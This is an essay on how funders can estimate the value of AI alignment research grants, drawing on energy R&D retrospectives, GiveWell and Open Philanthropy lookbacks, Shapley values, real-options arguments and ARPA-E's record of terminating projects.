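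The committee examined 17 cases in energy efficiency, which represented about 20% of the money spent in that area, and 22 in fossil energy, which represented about 73%. It chose the efficiency cases by judgment rather than by statistical sampling, aiming for a representative mix that included failures.

The National Research Council estimated that the efficiency programs it reviewed had realized about $30 billion in economic benefits, while all the department's efficiency research cost roughly $7 billion. This comparison is conservative because the reviewed cases represent only a fifth of that spending. Most of the benefits came from three fairly modest projects on buildings. The fossil energy programs produced nearly $11 billion in benefits. The fossil programs from 1986 to 2000 returned $7.4 billion on a cost of $4.5 billion, but the earlier ones, which the government started during an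 energy crisis, returned $3.4 billion on $6.0 billion. The committee valued the environmental benefits of both areas at a further $60–90 billion (its findings chapter gives $64 billion as the low end).

None of these totals includes a figure for knowledge. The committee expected to describe most options, knowledge and security benefits in words, and it warned against concentrating on realized economic benefits because they were the easiest to count. It also argued that failed projects "generate considerable knowledge" and that a research program with no failures is too cautious. That may well be true, but the review doesn't estimate what the failures were worth, which is the figure an alignment funder would find most useful.

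Its rules about what to count are more useful. The committee compared each technology with the next-best one available, so a new coal plant had to beat a state-of-the-art plant, not the average one already running. The department had often been less careful. For example, it left the next-best technology out of its figures for low-e windows, which have a coating that reduces heat loss, and so overstated their benefit. For a new tool that audits AI models, the fair comparison is with Petri or whatever other free tools are available at the time.

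The committee also excluded unintended improvements in unrelated technologies from the economic benefits unless there was a strong case that one line of research produced more of them than other lines would. Even then, it counted only the excess. The same reasoning applies to alignment grants. Almost any grant to a capable team produces some code and experience, and the next-best grant that the funder turned down would have done so as well. If *F* includes these ordinary by-products, the cost *K* should include them too.

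The committee had the most trouble estimating the department's share of the credit. Companies and other agencies had contributed to most of the projects, and the committee found no reliable way to quantify what the department had added. Instead, it described the department's role in each case, by which it meant "the outcome that would not have happened had DOE not acted", and used what it called conservative judgment. Alignment funders who share grantees have the same difficulty dividing credit.

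### Estimating benefits in advance

The National Academies later adapted the framework for funders, who, unlike retrospective reviewers, have to estimate a technology's value before they know whether it works. The main change is a decision tree with two branches, one in which the government funds the program and one in which it doesn't. The program's value is the difference between them.

The guidance illustrates this with invented numbers for a lighting program. With government funding, American companies have a 10% chance of reaching an efficiency of 150 lumens per watt, a 50% chance of reaching 100, and a 40% chance of making no progress. Without funding, the chances are zero, 30% and 70%. The tree also includes the chances that other countries make the same advances. The expected benefit to the United States is $3,136 million with the program and $2,323 million without it, so the program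 is worth $813 million. Crediting the program with the whole $3,136 million would overstate its contribution nearly fourfold.

The method gives less ambitious outcomes their own branches. The National Academies warn that counting only a program's most ambitious goal is likely to understate its benefits, because partial success is more probable and can still be worth a lot. In the lighting example, reaching 100 lumens per watt is five times as likely as reaching 150. The value of partial success resembles a fallback value, but the method counts only technologies that people end up using and deliberately gives no credit for knowledge gained.

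Reviewers also estimate the benefits separately for three possible futures: the official forecast, high oil and gas prices, and limits on carbon emissions. In an early trial, the expert panel thought that carbon sequestration would have value only if emissions were limited. The National Academies discourage reviewers from assigning probabilities to the futures and merging the results. An alignment funder could likewise report one value for the verifier if regulators require safety proofs and another if they don't. But the two-stage formula takes a single *S*, so the funder has to estimate how likely that requirement is.

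Other evaluators have tried to give knowledge a more prominent place. *Estimating the Benefits of Government-Sponsored Energy R&D* (Lee, Jordan and colleagues, 2003) summarizes a conference where 150 experts discussed the 2001 framework. Many of them wanted knowledge to be a separate type of benefit, alongside economic and environmental benefits, instead of a column for whatever was uncertain. They suggested dividing it into ideas, research tools, human capital, communities of practice, and spin-offs, which would suit alignment research quite well. The department's 2009 method, described in *New Benefit-cost Methodology For Evaluating Renewable And Energy Efficiency Programs* (Ruegg and Jordan, 2010), added knowledge as a fourth type of benefit, and evaluators applied the method to wind, solar, geothermal and vehicle research.

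### How long the lead lasts

The 18-month figure in the simulator estimate is a guess about what other people would have done, and *S* is directly proportional to it. The National Research Council avoided making this guess project by project. It usually assumed that a successful program had brought a technology to market five years earlier than private companies would have alone. It therefore counted only equipment that people had installed by 2000 or would install by 2005. In the rare cases where it thought nobody else would have developed the technology, it used a later cutoff and recorded the reasons.

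The five-year lead and the 2005 cutoff can give different results. For a technology that reached the market in 1985, a five-year lead justifies credit for roughly five years of extra use, but a 2005 cutoff counts 20 years of installations. Many participants at the 2002 conference wanted evaluators to estimate the lead case by case and submit their reasoning to peer review. According to Lee and colleagues, several also favored asking the companies involved.

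Five years is far too long for most alignment software. AI systems now do some AI research work, including much of the programming, and a team copying a tool can use the same systems as the team that built it. If this lets the rival team finish its simulator in a third of the time, the lead shrinks from 18 months to 6, and *S* drops from 6 to 2.

But the simulator's users also have AI systems. If they can run three times as many experiments a month, each month of early access might be worth three times as much, which would bring *S* back to 6. The value therefore depends on whether AI speeds up building research tools more than it speeds up using them. AI could also do the tedious work of adapting the old simulator, which would lower the yearly benefit.

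Asking the two or three most likely groups when they would have released a particular tool would probably be more informative than using general measures of AI progress. Those measures, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes or the length of the tasks that a model can finish, are of little help because the release date depends partly on whether anyone else wanted to build the tool.

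For software and benchmarks, a default of six to twelve months seems reasonable, with written reasons for anything longer. This range is a judgment call. Some components should get more time because AI does less to help a rival reproduce them. A dataset that requires two years of observing human volunteers still takes about two years, and getting an electricity company's permission to use its records can be just as slow. A product can also become obsolete before a rival appears, in which case its useful life sets the limit.

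### Evidence from past grants and forecasts

Ideally, a funder would look up what previous components turned out to be worth. Alignment funders do not seem to have published such a record, but retrospectives, surveys and forecasts cover parts of it.

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier. He excluded five because of perceived conflicts of interest and rated the remaining 23, worth $803,650. Six had been more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

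Sempere first suspected that those six had failed. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. This distinction matters for judging the grantee, but less for fallback value, because a tool is unlikely to have many users if interested researchers can't find it by searching.

Sempere's ratings compare each grant with expectations, so they don't show what the unsuccessful grants produced. They do show that use is much easier to measure than benefit. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he noted that its value depended on whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, which was still uncertain.

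The best recent successors come from global health. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, began publishing "lookbacks" on its past grants in 2025. *Looking Back to Give Better*, its summary of a June 2026 webinar, describes several examples. A $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in Nigeria was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had estimated. A program distributing mosquito nets performed about as expected. A grant of around $65 million for chlorine dispensers had only about a third of the expected users. GiveWell learned this partly from an independent study; the charity's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use. An alignment funder who relies on a grantee's own count of downloads could likewise overestimate use.

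The fourth example was advice to the Tanzanian government on treating pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the recommended drug rose from 48% to 90%, but the government had already been working toward this, so GiveWell was less confident about how much of the change the grants caused. GiveWell's *May 2026 updates* (2026) add a 2021 grant for fortified flour that did far better than predicted. Even careful lookbacks need checking. GiveWell's staff found an error in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* 12 days after publication and corrected it.

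The five selected lookbacks show that a professional evaluator can be wrong by a factor of two or three about how many people a program will reach, even in a field where it can survey households. Estimates of who will adopt an alignment tool are unlikely to be more accurate. The lookbacks can't establish an average error, because there are only five and they were selected.

Forecasts made before a grant are another source. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants in all its cause areas. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been judged true or false. Those 743 had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster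 who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Predictions above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. The staff's main weakness was resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't, on which they scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. A forecaster would get about the same score by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% of the events happened and one in which 31% did. In the power-grid example, the review at the end of stage 1 was worthless unless the experts were right more than about 86% of the time.

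This comparison is a little unfair, because most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to make, and reviewers at the end of stage 1 would have results to examine. But the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which may have made the predictions look more accurate than they were. The predictions were also about events such as hiring staff or reaching a milestone, so predictions like these could help a funder estimate the chance that a component works or finds users, but not how much it would benefit those users.

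GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar exercise with 660 forecasts, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about likely events and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. Events they gave an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time. They and their grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines, which can substantially overstate the value of a component with a short lead. If the simulator arrives six months late and the rival's arrives on time, the lead falls from 18 months to 12 and *S* falls from 6 to 4.

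Some researchers skip the individual steps and ask experts for values directly. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine grants. They compared pairs of grants, then compared each grant with a reference grant in its category. A researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, different researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, which might reflect shared knowledge or social pressure. The process took an estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and Sempere recommends more detailed methods for important decisions.

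More detailed methods have problems too. Sempere also multiplied the chances along a single path to impact to estimate how much one grantee, a centre for research on AI governance, had reduced existential risk. His first answer was 0.081%, but when he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52%, more than six times as much. Part of the gap is an arithmetic mistake, because his original inputs multiply to 0.16%. Writing the steps down lets other people find such mistakes, which they couldn't do with a bare opinion that one grant is worth three times another.

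Experts who share a background can also agree on values that outsiders find implausible. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader objected to valuing a 5% improvement in US AI policy about the same as 13 technical academics or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. The reader, who admitted to being biased, thought respondents had greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the American government.

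Retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for work after seeing its results, could supply better data. A payment for a simulator that eight groups already use would reflect actual adoption. But with only one or two buyers, the payment is still the buyer's estimate, limited by the buyer's budget. People would also mostly submit products that had succeeded, so to learn what an average component is worth, the funder would need records of components that nobody submitted.

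### Why the most attractive estimates are too high

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, its estimates for the components it chooses will tend to be too high. A component can rank highest because it is valuable or because the funder overestimated it, and usually both are true to some extent. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

Suppose the true values of ten components follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 2. The funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. Even if nobody exaggerates, on average the highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.9, but the component it belongs to will be worth only about 3.4.

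The remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the funder would have expected of a typical component before studying this one. If *m* is the prior's mean, *s* its standard deviation and *e* the standard deviation of the estimate's error, then

corrected value = *m* + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (estimate − *m*).

The simulator's estimate was 6. With the same prior and error as before, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2, so the corrected value is 2 + 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 2.8. The funder moves only a fifth of the way from 2 to 6 because the estimate is much less precise than the prior.

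An estimate of 6 has an error of 4 if each of its four inputs is typically off by about 31% and the errors are independent. If the inputs were typically off by 50%, the error would be about 7 and the corrected value about 2.3.

Correcting *S* from 6 to 2.8 lowers the value of the power-grid grant from 4.86 to 3.87, but the funder should still make it. In the borderline version, where stage 1 cost 8, the correction lowers the grant's value from 0.86 to −0.13, which changes the decision. Without the correction, the funder would be justifying the grant with a fallback value that was mostly estimation error.

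The correction can also change which of two components ranks higher. Suppose a second product is estimated at only 5, but the funder has interviewed its users and believes the error is about 1. Its corrected value is 4.4, well above the simulator's 2.8. Without the correction, the funder would prefer the simulator, and vague estimates would have an advantage over careful ones.

The prior mean of 2 is invented. A funder could replace it by reviewing 20 or 30 old grants and roughly valuing whatever is still in use, including the many cases where the value is zero. Until then, the funder should state the prior openly and test a few others. A funder that has already lowered the adoption rate out of caution should undo that before applying the formula, or it will correct for the same optimism twice.

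A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. The National Research Council found that a few projects produced most of the benefits of energy research, and many of the researchers in Sempere's experiment assigned most of the value to a single grant. If the value of components is similarly concentrated, the formula could undervalue the rare exceptional one. Strong evidence of use, such as several groups already depending on a prototype, would be a good reason to trust a high estimate.

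The core payoff, the value of 100 for a complete safety guarantee, needs the same correction because it is also an estimate, and probably a much vaguer one than the value of a simulator. A funder who corrects only the fallback value will favor ambitious agendas because nobody has checked their largest number. If the correction lowered the core payoff from 100 to 60, the power-grid grant would be worth 0.27 instead of 3.87.

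## How the same benefit gets counted twice

A funder that has estimated a component's value carefully can still add it to the total more than once. This matters because the totals are small. With the original estimate of 6 for the world model, the power-grid grant's total value was 4.86, so adding an extra 6 would more than double that.

### Counting a component when the agenda succeeds

Suppose the funder always pays for the verifier once the world model exists. The world model works 40% of the time, and the verifier then works 25% of the time.

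| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model fails | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| World model works, verifier fails | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Both work | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The expected benefit is 11.8. The expected cost is 8, because the funder always pays 4 for stage 1 and pays 10 for stage 2 in 40% of cases. The grant is therefore worth 3.8, of which 1.8 comes from fallback value.

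Multiplying the 6 by the 40% chance that the world model works is an easy mistake, and gives 2.4 instead of 1.8. That 40% includes the cases in which the verifier works too, and the core payoff of 100 already includes the world model in those cases. Adding the full 6 is a bigger mistake, because in 60% of cases there is no simulator. An applicant invites this mistake by promising that the field will have a grid simulator even if the project fails.

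These differences can change a decision. If stage 1 cost 8 instead of 4, the grant would be worth −0.2 with the correct addition, 0.4 with an addition of 2.4, and 4 with an addition of 6.

A funder can avoid double counting by listing the outcomes and giving each one a single value. Alternatively, the funder can credit the world model whenever it works, as long as the verifier gets credit only for raising the total from 6 to 100. The result is the same: 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 94 = 11.8.

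The funder should also check what the 100 covers. If the estimate included only blackouts and left out the research groups that would use the simulator, those uses are extra. The funder should then count them even when the agenda succeeds, and 2.4 is the right figure.

### Two agendas that could produce the same tool

Suppose a funder supports two independent agendas, each with a 40% chance of producing the same tool, worth 6. Considered alone, each agenda's tool has an expected value of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so a spreadsheet with one row per grant will show a total of 4.8. But a second copy of the tool adds nothing. The chance that at least one agenda produces the tool is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so their combined expected value is 0.64 × 6 = 3.84. The spreadsheet overstates the total by 0.96 because it counts the tool twice in the 16% of cases where both agendas succeed.

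If the first grant is worth 2.4, the second therefore adds 1.44, and a third would add only 0.86. The overlap is worse if the teams rely on the same idea, because they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the second grant adds nothing. But a second copy may have some value of its own if it arrives sooner or works on models that the first can't handle.

People who model health programs have the same problem. Vivarium's *Double Counting Issues*, guidance for simulating such programs, gives the example of two supplements for pregnant women. One contains iron and folic acid, and the other contains both plus other micronutrients. Adding the full effects of the two supplements would count the iron and folic acid twice, so the modelers measure the richer supplement's effect relative to the simpler one's. An alignment funder could likewise value a proposed auditing tool by what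 it would add to the tools its other grantees are already building.

The opposite mistake is to value every grant as if it came last. Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, imagines three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so together the three seem to contribute 37.5% of the vaccine's value. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Adding the teams one at a time gives this correct total, because the first contributes 50%, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. For the alignment tool, valuing each grant as if it came last gives a total of 2.88, which is 0.96 too low.

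### Two funders who both claim the credit

Suppose different funders pay for the world model and the verifier, and both components work. The verifier would be worth nothing without the world model, so the world model's funder can truthfully claim that all 100 units of benefit depended on its grant. The world model would still be worth 6 without the verifier, so the verifier's funder can truthfully claim 94. The two claims add up to 194 units, although the project produced only 100.

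The National Research Council found no reliable formula for dividing such credit and relied on judgment. Game theorists do have a formula, the *Shapley value*. It treats the contributors as joining the project one at a time and measures how much the total rises as each one joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders of joining.

Two funders can join in only two orders. If the world model's funder joins first, it adds 6, and the verifier's funder then adds 94. If the verifier's funder joins first, it adds nothing, and the world model's funder then adds 100. Averaging the two orders gives the world model's funder (6 + 100)/2 = 53 and the verifier's funder (94 + 0)/2 = 47.

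For *n* contributors, let *v*(*T*) be the value that a group *T* would produce without the others. The Shapley value of contributor *i* is the sum, over every group *T* that excludes *i*, of

[|*T*|! × (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* and *i*) − *v*(*T*)],

where |*T*| is the number of members in *T*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group joins before *i*.

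In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the formula to donors. Its credits always add up to the total, contributors with interchangeable roles get equal credit, and someone who never adds anything gets none. It is the only formula with these properties for which the credit for two projects together also equals the sum of the credits for each.

Sempere also thinks Shapley values lead to better decisions. In an example he borrows from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a joint project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 15 units from joining it and 10 from a separate project. They therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would get credit for only 7.5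 units from the joint project, so they would choose the separate ones.

Counterfactual claims can also add up to less than the total benefit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and each would have done it without the other, so the counterfactual impact of each was zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

Halstead, in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, defends the ordinary counterfactual. On his account, the claims of 100 and 94 are both correct, because each funder has compared the actual world with one in which it had done nothing. The mistake is to add the two figures, since each rests on a different comparison. What the funders achieved together is the difference between the actual world and one in which neither had acted, which is 100.

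In a reply to critics, Halstead describes an objection to dividing the credit. A project will produce $1 billion of benefits if one more person contributes $2, but that person's share of the credit is only a billionth, or $1, so the contribution doesn't seem worth making. The objection is right if everyone else has already paid, because the last $2 then buys $1 billion of benefits. If a billion people are still deciding whether to give $2 each, the project would cost $2 billion and they should all refuse.

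The verifier's funder is the last contributor, because the world model already exists. At the review, stage 2 was worth funding if its chance of success was above 10/94, or about 10.6%. A funder who counted only its Shapley credit of 47 would require a chance above 10/47, or about 21.3%. That funder would turn down a verifier with a 15% chance of success and give up an expected 4.1 units (0.15 × 94 − 10).

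The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested applying Shapley values when other people's decisions are still "live". Manheim agrees, but argues that large funders' decisions usually are live, because the funders respond to one another year after year. His example is GiveWell, which considers whether its grants will lead bigger health funders such as the Global Fund to give less. He worries that a funder who counts only its counterfactual impact will try to shift costs onto other funders instead of cooperating with them.

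Shapley values can give bad advice even when every decision is still open. In the comments on Manheim's post, one reader gave the vaccine a value of 8 and each team a cost of 2. One team is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2, two teams are worth 6 − 4 = 2, and three are worth 7 − 6 = 1, so adding the third team lowers the total by 1. But when all three are deciding, each has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so all three go ahead.

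Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that the teams should also consider their other options, because a positive value only means that joining is better than doing nothing. This answer doesn't help if the cost of 2 already represents what the money would do elsewhere, as costs do in the power-grid example. The case also seems to contradict Sempere's informal proof that donors who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will maximize the total.

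Simple counterfactual reasoning does no better here. If each team assumes that the other two will try, it expects to add 0.125 × 8 = 1 at a cost of 2, so nobody develops the vaccine. The reader who proposed the numbers suggested a more practical solution, that the three teams talk to each other and decide how many should try. That may be hard for strangers with different goals, but a few alignment funders who share evaluators should be able to do it.

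Shapley values also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Sempere describes a charity that sends vaccination reminders alongside a government program. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is a single contributor, but only about 45,000 if the government is ten separate agencies. In the power-grid example, if the verifier needed two funders instead of one, the credit for the world model would fall from 53 to about 37, even though the research would be the same.

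A funder deciding whether to make one more grant should therefore value the grant by the difference it would make, given what other funders are likely to do. Shapley values are better suited to sharing out a benefit that already exists, for instance when two funders publish their results or when a retroactive funder divides a prize.

### Stopping points that save the same money

Double counting can also occur within a single grant. Trigeorgis (1993) showed in *The Nature of Option Interactions and the Valuation of Investments* that the combined value of several real options on one project generally differs from the sum of their separate values. The interactions can be small or large, and positive or negative, depending on the types of options, their order, how far apart they are, and how far each is "in the money", meaning how much the owner would gain by using it now.

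The power-grid grant already has a review before stage 2. Suppose the funder also splits the stage 2 payment into two installments of 5, with a free test in between that shows for certain whether the verifier will work. After a good review, where the verifier has a 45% chance, starting stage 2 is worth −5 + 0.45 × (100 − 5) + 0.55 × 6 = 41.05, up from 38.3. After a bad review, where it has a 5% chance, starting is worth −5 + 0.05 × (100 − 5) + 0.95 × 6 = 5.45, up from 0.7. The funder should still stop after a bad review and keep the 6, but stopping now gains it only 0.55 instead of 5.3.

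| Stopping points once the world model works | Value of the grant |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Review before stage 2 | 4.86 |
| Test halfway through stage 2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 5.41 |

The review alone adds 1.06 to the grant's value of 3.8 without either stopping point, and the test alone adds 1.5. These sum to 6.36, but the grant with both is worth only 5.41, because much of the value of each comes from saving money on the same hopeless verifiers. This overlap also lowers the amount the funder should pay for the review. Once the world model exists, a review that always distinguishes a 45% chance from a 5% chance is worth $265,000 without the test, but only $27,500 with it.

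Some options are worth more together than apart. A review is worthless without the right to stop, because the funder will continue whatever it learns. Once the world model exists, the right to stop is also worthless without a review or a test, because the verifier's average chance of success is 25%, well above the threshold for continuing. Together, the review and the right to stop are worth 1.06.

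Other options barely interact. The right to stop when the world model fails adds 6, and the right to stop after a bad review adds 1.06. Together they add 7.06, because a world model that fails never reaches the review.

The remedy is to put all the options into one decision tree and work backwards, as the two-stage formula does with a single review. Adding separate option and abandonment values, as Van Putten and MacMillan do, requires particular care to avoid counting the same flexibility in both. For projects too complicated for a tree, *An Extension of Least Squares Monte Carlo Simulation for Multi-options Problems* describes a method that splits the project into simple options, values them by computer simulation and corrects for their interactions. The tree for a grant with two or three stopping points should fit on one page, without the need for simulation.

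### Valuing the portfolio with and without the grant

One accounting rule prevents all of these errors. The funder estimates the value of its whole portfolio with the grant, estimates it again without the grant, and takes the difference. If *W*(*P*) is the expected value of what happens when the funder makes the set of grants *P*, then

value of grant *g* = *W*(*P* with *g*) − *W*(*P* without *g*).

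The estimates with and without the grant cover the same total budget, so the one without it includes whatever the funder would do with the money instead. Both assume the funder makes the best choice at every later stopping point. Each estimate counts a tool once, however many grants could have produced it, and values a complete safety guarantee at 100, whoever paid for its parts.

The hard part is working out what would have happened without the grant. Halstead warns against assuming that everyone else would have acted exactly as they did with it. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, and the British aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them. The department instead spends that money on something that Sempere, in his version of the example, assumes is half as valuable. The foundation's impact is then $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000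 worth of bed nets, not $1 million. An alignment funder who pays for a simulator that another funder was about to support has to make the same adjustment.

The National Research Council did not count the jobs that energy research created, because spending the same money on another program would also have created jobs. It also excluded activities that merely moved wealth from one region to another. In alignment research, a grantee can build an impressive team by hiring people away from other alignment groups. Only the grantee's gain minus the other groups' loss belongs in the total.

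Testing grants one at a time can still miss a valuable combination. The world model costs 4 but is worth only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 if nobody will fund the verifier. The verifier costs 10 and is worth nothing if nobody has funded the world model. A funder that tests each grant separately against its current portfolio will therefore reject both, even though the pair, with the review in between, is worth 4.86. Côté and Steuwer (2022), who are broadly sympathetic to effective altruism, criticize this kind of marginal reasoning on practical grounds in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*.

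The funder can avoid the problem by adding and removing whole groups of related grants as well as single ones. A dozen grants make 4,096 possible portfolios, which is too many to estimate by hand. But most grants have little effect on each other's value, so the funder needs joint estimates only for those that might produce the same tool or that depend on each other's components.

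## Keeping fallback value from excusing failure

All of these calculations assume that the funder makes the best choice at every stopping point. But at the review, the funder will be talking to a team it likes about a project it chose, and the team will have a working component to show, so the funder may be reluctant to stop. If it pays for stage 2 regardless of the review, the power-grid grant is worth 3.8 instead of 4.86. In the borderline version, where stage 1 costs 8, the value falls from 0.86 to −0.2, so that grant is worth making only if there is at least a 19% chance that the funder will stop after a bad review.

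Fallback value makes stopping harder because it gives everyone involved something good to say about a failing project.

### Why research projects are hard to abandon

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies apply the term "real option" to many projects they will never manage to abandon. A stock option is easy to give up because its owner can't change what the share is worth, can look up the price at any time, and knows when the option expires. In a research project, the team's own work changes the value, nobody quotes a price, and there is usually no expiry date.

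It is also impossible to prove that a project has failed, because a missed milestone shows only that this team didn't reach it with this much time and money. If a verifier fails on a regional power grid, a faster search for proofs or another year of work might fix it. Adner and Levinthal compare this to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. Projects have the opposite asymmetry, since one success is enough to show that a technology can work.

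Even an unsuccessful experiment can suggest uses nobody had in mind at the start. For example, a verifier that can't handle power grids might still check railway signals. These uses played no part in the decision to begin the project, but they become the reason to continue it. Each one is plausible and new ones keep appearing, so it is hard to say when the team has run out of them.

The people running a project usually want it to continue. Adner and Levinthal distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with 20 projects can lose one without much pain, but the careers of that project's managers depend on it. They may honestly see more promise in it, partly because they don't see what else the company could do with the money. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end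 but kept reprieving.

If the funder is unlikely to stop a project, or likely to stop it late, the project never had the option value that justified it. Paying in small amounts doesn't help, because the benefit comes from being able to stop paying.

Their remedy is for the company to fix the technical approach and the intended market when the project starts, set milestones, and enforce strict deadlines. They doubt that a whole company could bind itself in this way, but think a project team could. But a team with a fixed scope may be unable to pursue a promising discovery, so they think real options suit a foreign factory or a technology license better than a new technology with many possible designs and uses. Most alignment agendas are closer to the new technology.

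### The reply and the rejoinder

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a company can also expand, shrink or redirect a project. On their account, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the company preferential access to them. An open-ended project would then have plenty of option value, whereas Adner and Levinthal would hesitate to credit it with any.

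They also object that stopping criteria written in advance can reflect only what people knew at the time. They imagine a ship's captain searching for gold along an uncharted river. The captain has to change course at each bend, and the gold turns out to be closer to the coast than expected, which makes a railroad more useful than boats. A captain following a rigid plan would have ignored these discoveries.

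Their real example is less clear-cut. In 2001, McGrath advised a team that was planning a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. The team switched to small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it already existed. The company later shut the venture down and turned the work into a complement to an existing business. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that cheap early stages make a project easier to redirect. It could also show a project that failed at its original aim and survived by acquiring another. They do not report what the redirected work was worth, which a funder would need to know to tell the two apart.

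They agree that unwarranted hope is expensive. But they blame failures such as Iridium, the satellite phone project, on companies applying options reasoning with too little discipline, not on the theory itself. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, reply that this mistakes a strategic tradeoff for an implementation problem. A company that makes its projects easy to abandon becomes less able to pursue what it discovers through them, however well it manages them.

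Adner and Levinthal have the better argument about what to count in advance, though McGrath and colleagues are right that unforeseen uses can be valuable. A funder has to estimate a grant's value before paying for it, and can estimate the value of a choice nobody has described only from the record of similar grants.

The tradeoff is also milder for grants than for companies. When a company closes a project, the team may have nowhere else to take its discovery, whereas researchers whose grant ends can apply again or approach another funder. A funder can therefore set quite a strict scope for each grant without limiting what researchers go on to study.

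*Real Options Logic Revisited* offers some evidence from companies on whether this kind of management works. It separates three habits in product development: investing in stages, committing little at first, and moving resources between projects. Companies that invested in stages had higher sales of new products, while neither of the other habits had a direct effect on its own. The result is mildly encouraging for staged grants, but sales are a poor stand-in for progress on alignment.

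### What ARPA-E did with the power to stop

A better comparison for a grantmaker is the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), an American government agency that funds risky energy technology. Its program directors meet each team at least quarterly and can end, shrink or extend its project, whereas most public funders leave researchers alone after awarding a grant.

*ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), a National Academies chapter, cites a 2016 analysis by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney of the agency's first six years. ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 5.7%. The average award was $2.3 million, and on average, staff increased a project's budget by $0.2 million and extended it by half a year. Staff did stop some projects, but the typical change was an extension.

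Program directors rated each project every quarter. Green meant on track, yellow meant the team had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed major milestones and might not recover. They gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
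| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

All but three of the 25 terminated projects were rated red when they ended, so staff rarely terminated a project that was doing well. But a red rating usually didn't lead to termination. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. If that share holds for the 440 completed projects, about 172 of them were red at some point, and staff terminated roughly one in eight of those.

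Whether that is too few depends on how many of the others deserved to continue. A red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, which may be a reason for patience, but this figure is probably too high for red projects in general because a project that staff had just ended could not receive another rating. Staff could also change the milestones they rated projects against. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least a quarter of the periods measured.

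A changed milestone could mean that the team had learned something, or that the program director was making a failing project look healthier. Researchers can't tell which from ARPA-E's database. It recorded when staff created or deleted a milestone, but often not when they only rewrote its target. The National Academies note that to study the effects of such changes, researchers would need a control group and a record of exactly why the agency made each change.

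*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) re-examined ARPA-E's internal data and found that changes to projects, especially to timelines, responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that ARPA-E had shortened or cut were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Comparing projects of similar size matters because smaller projects would be expected to produce less anyway.

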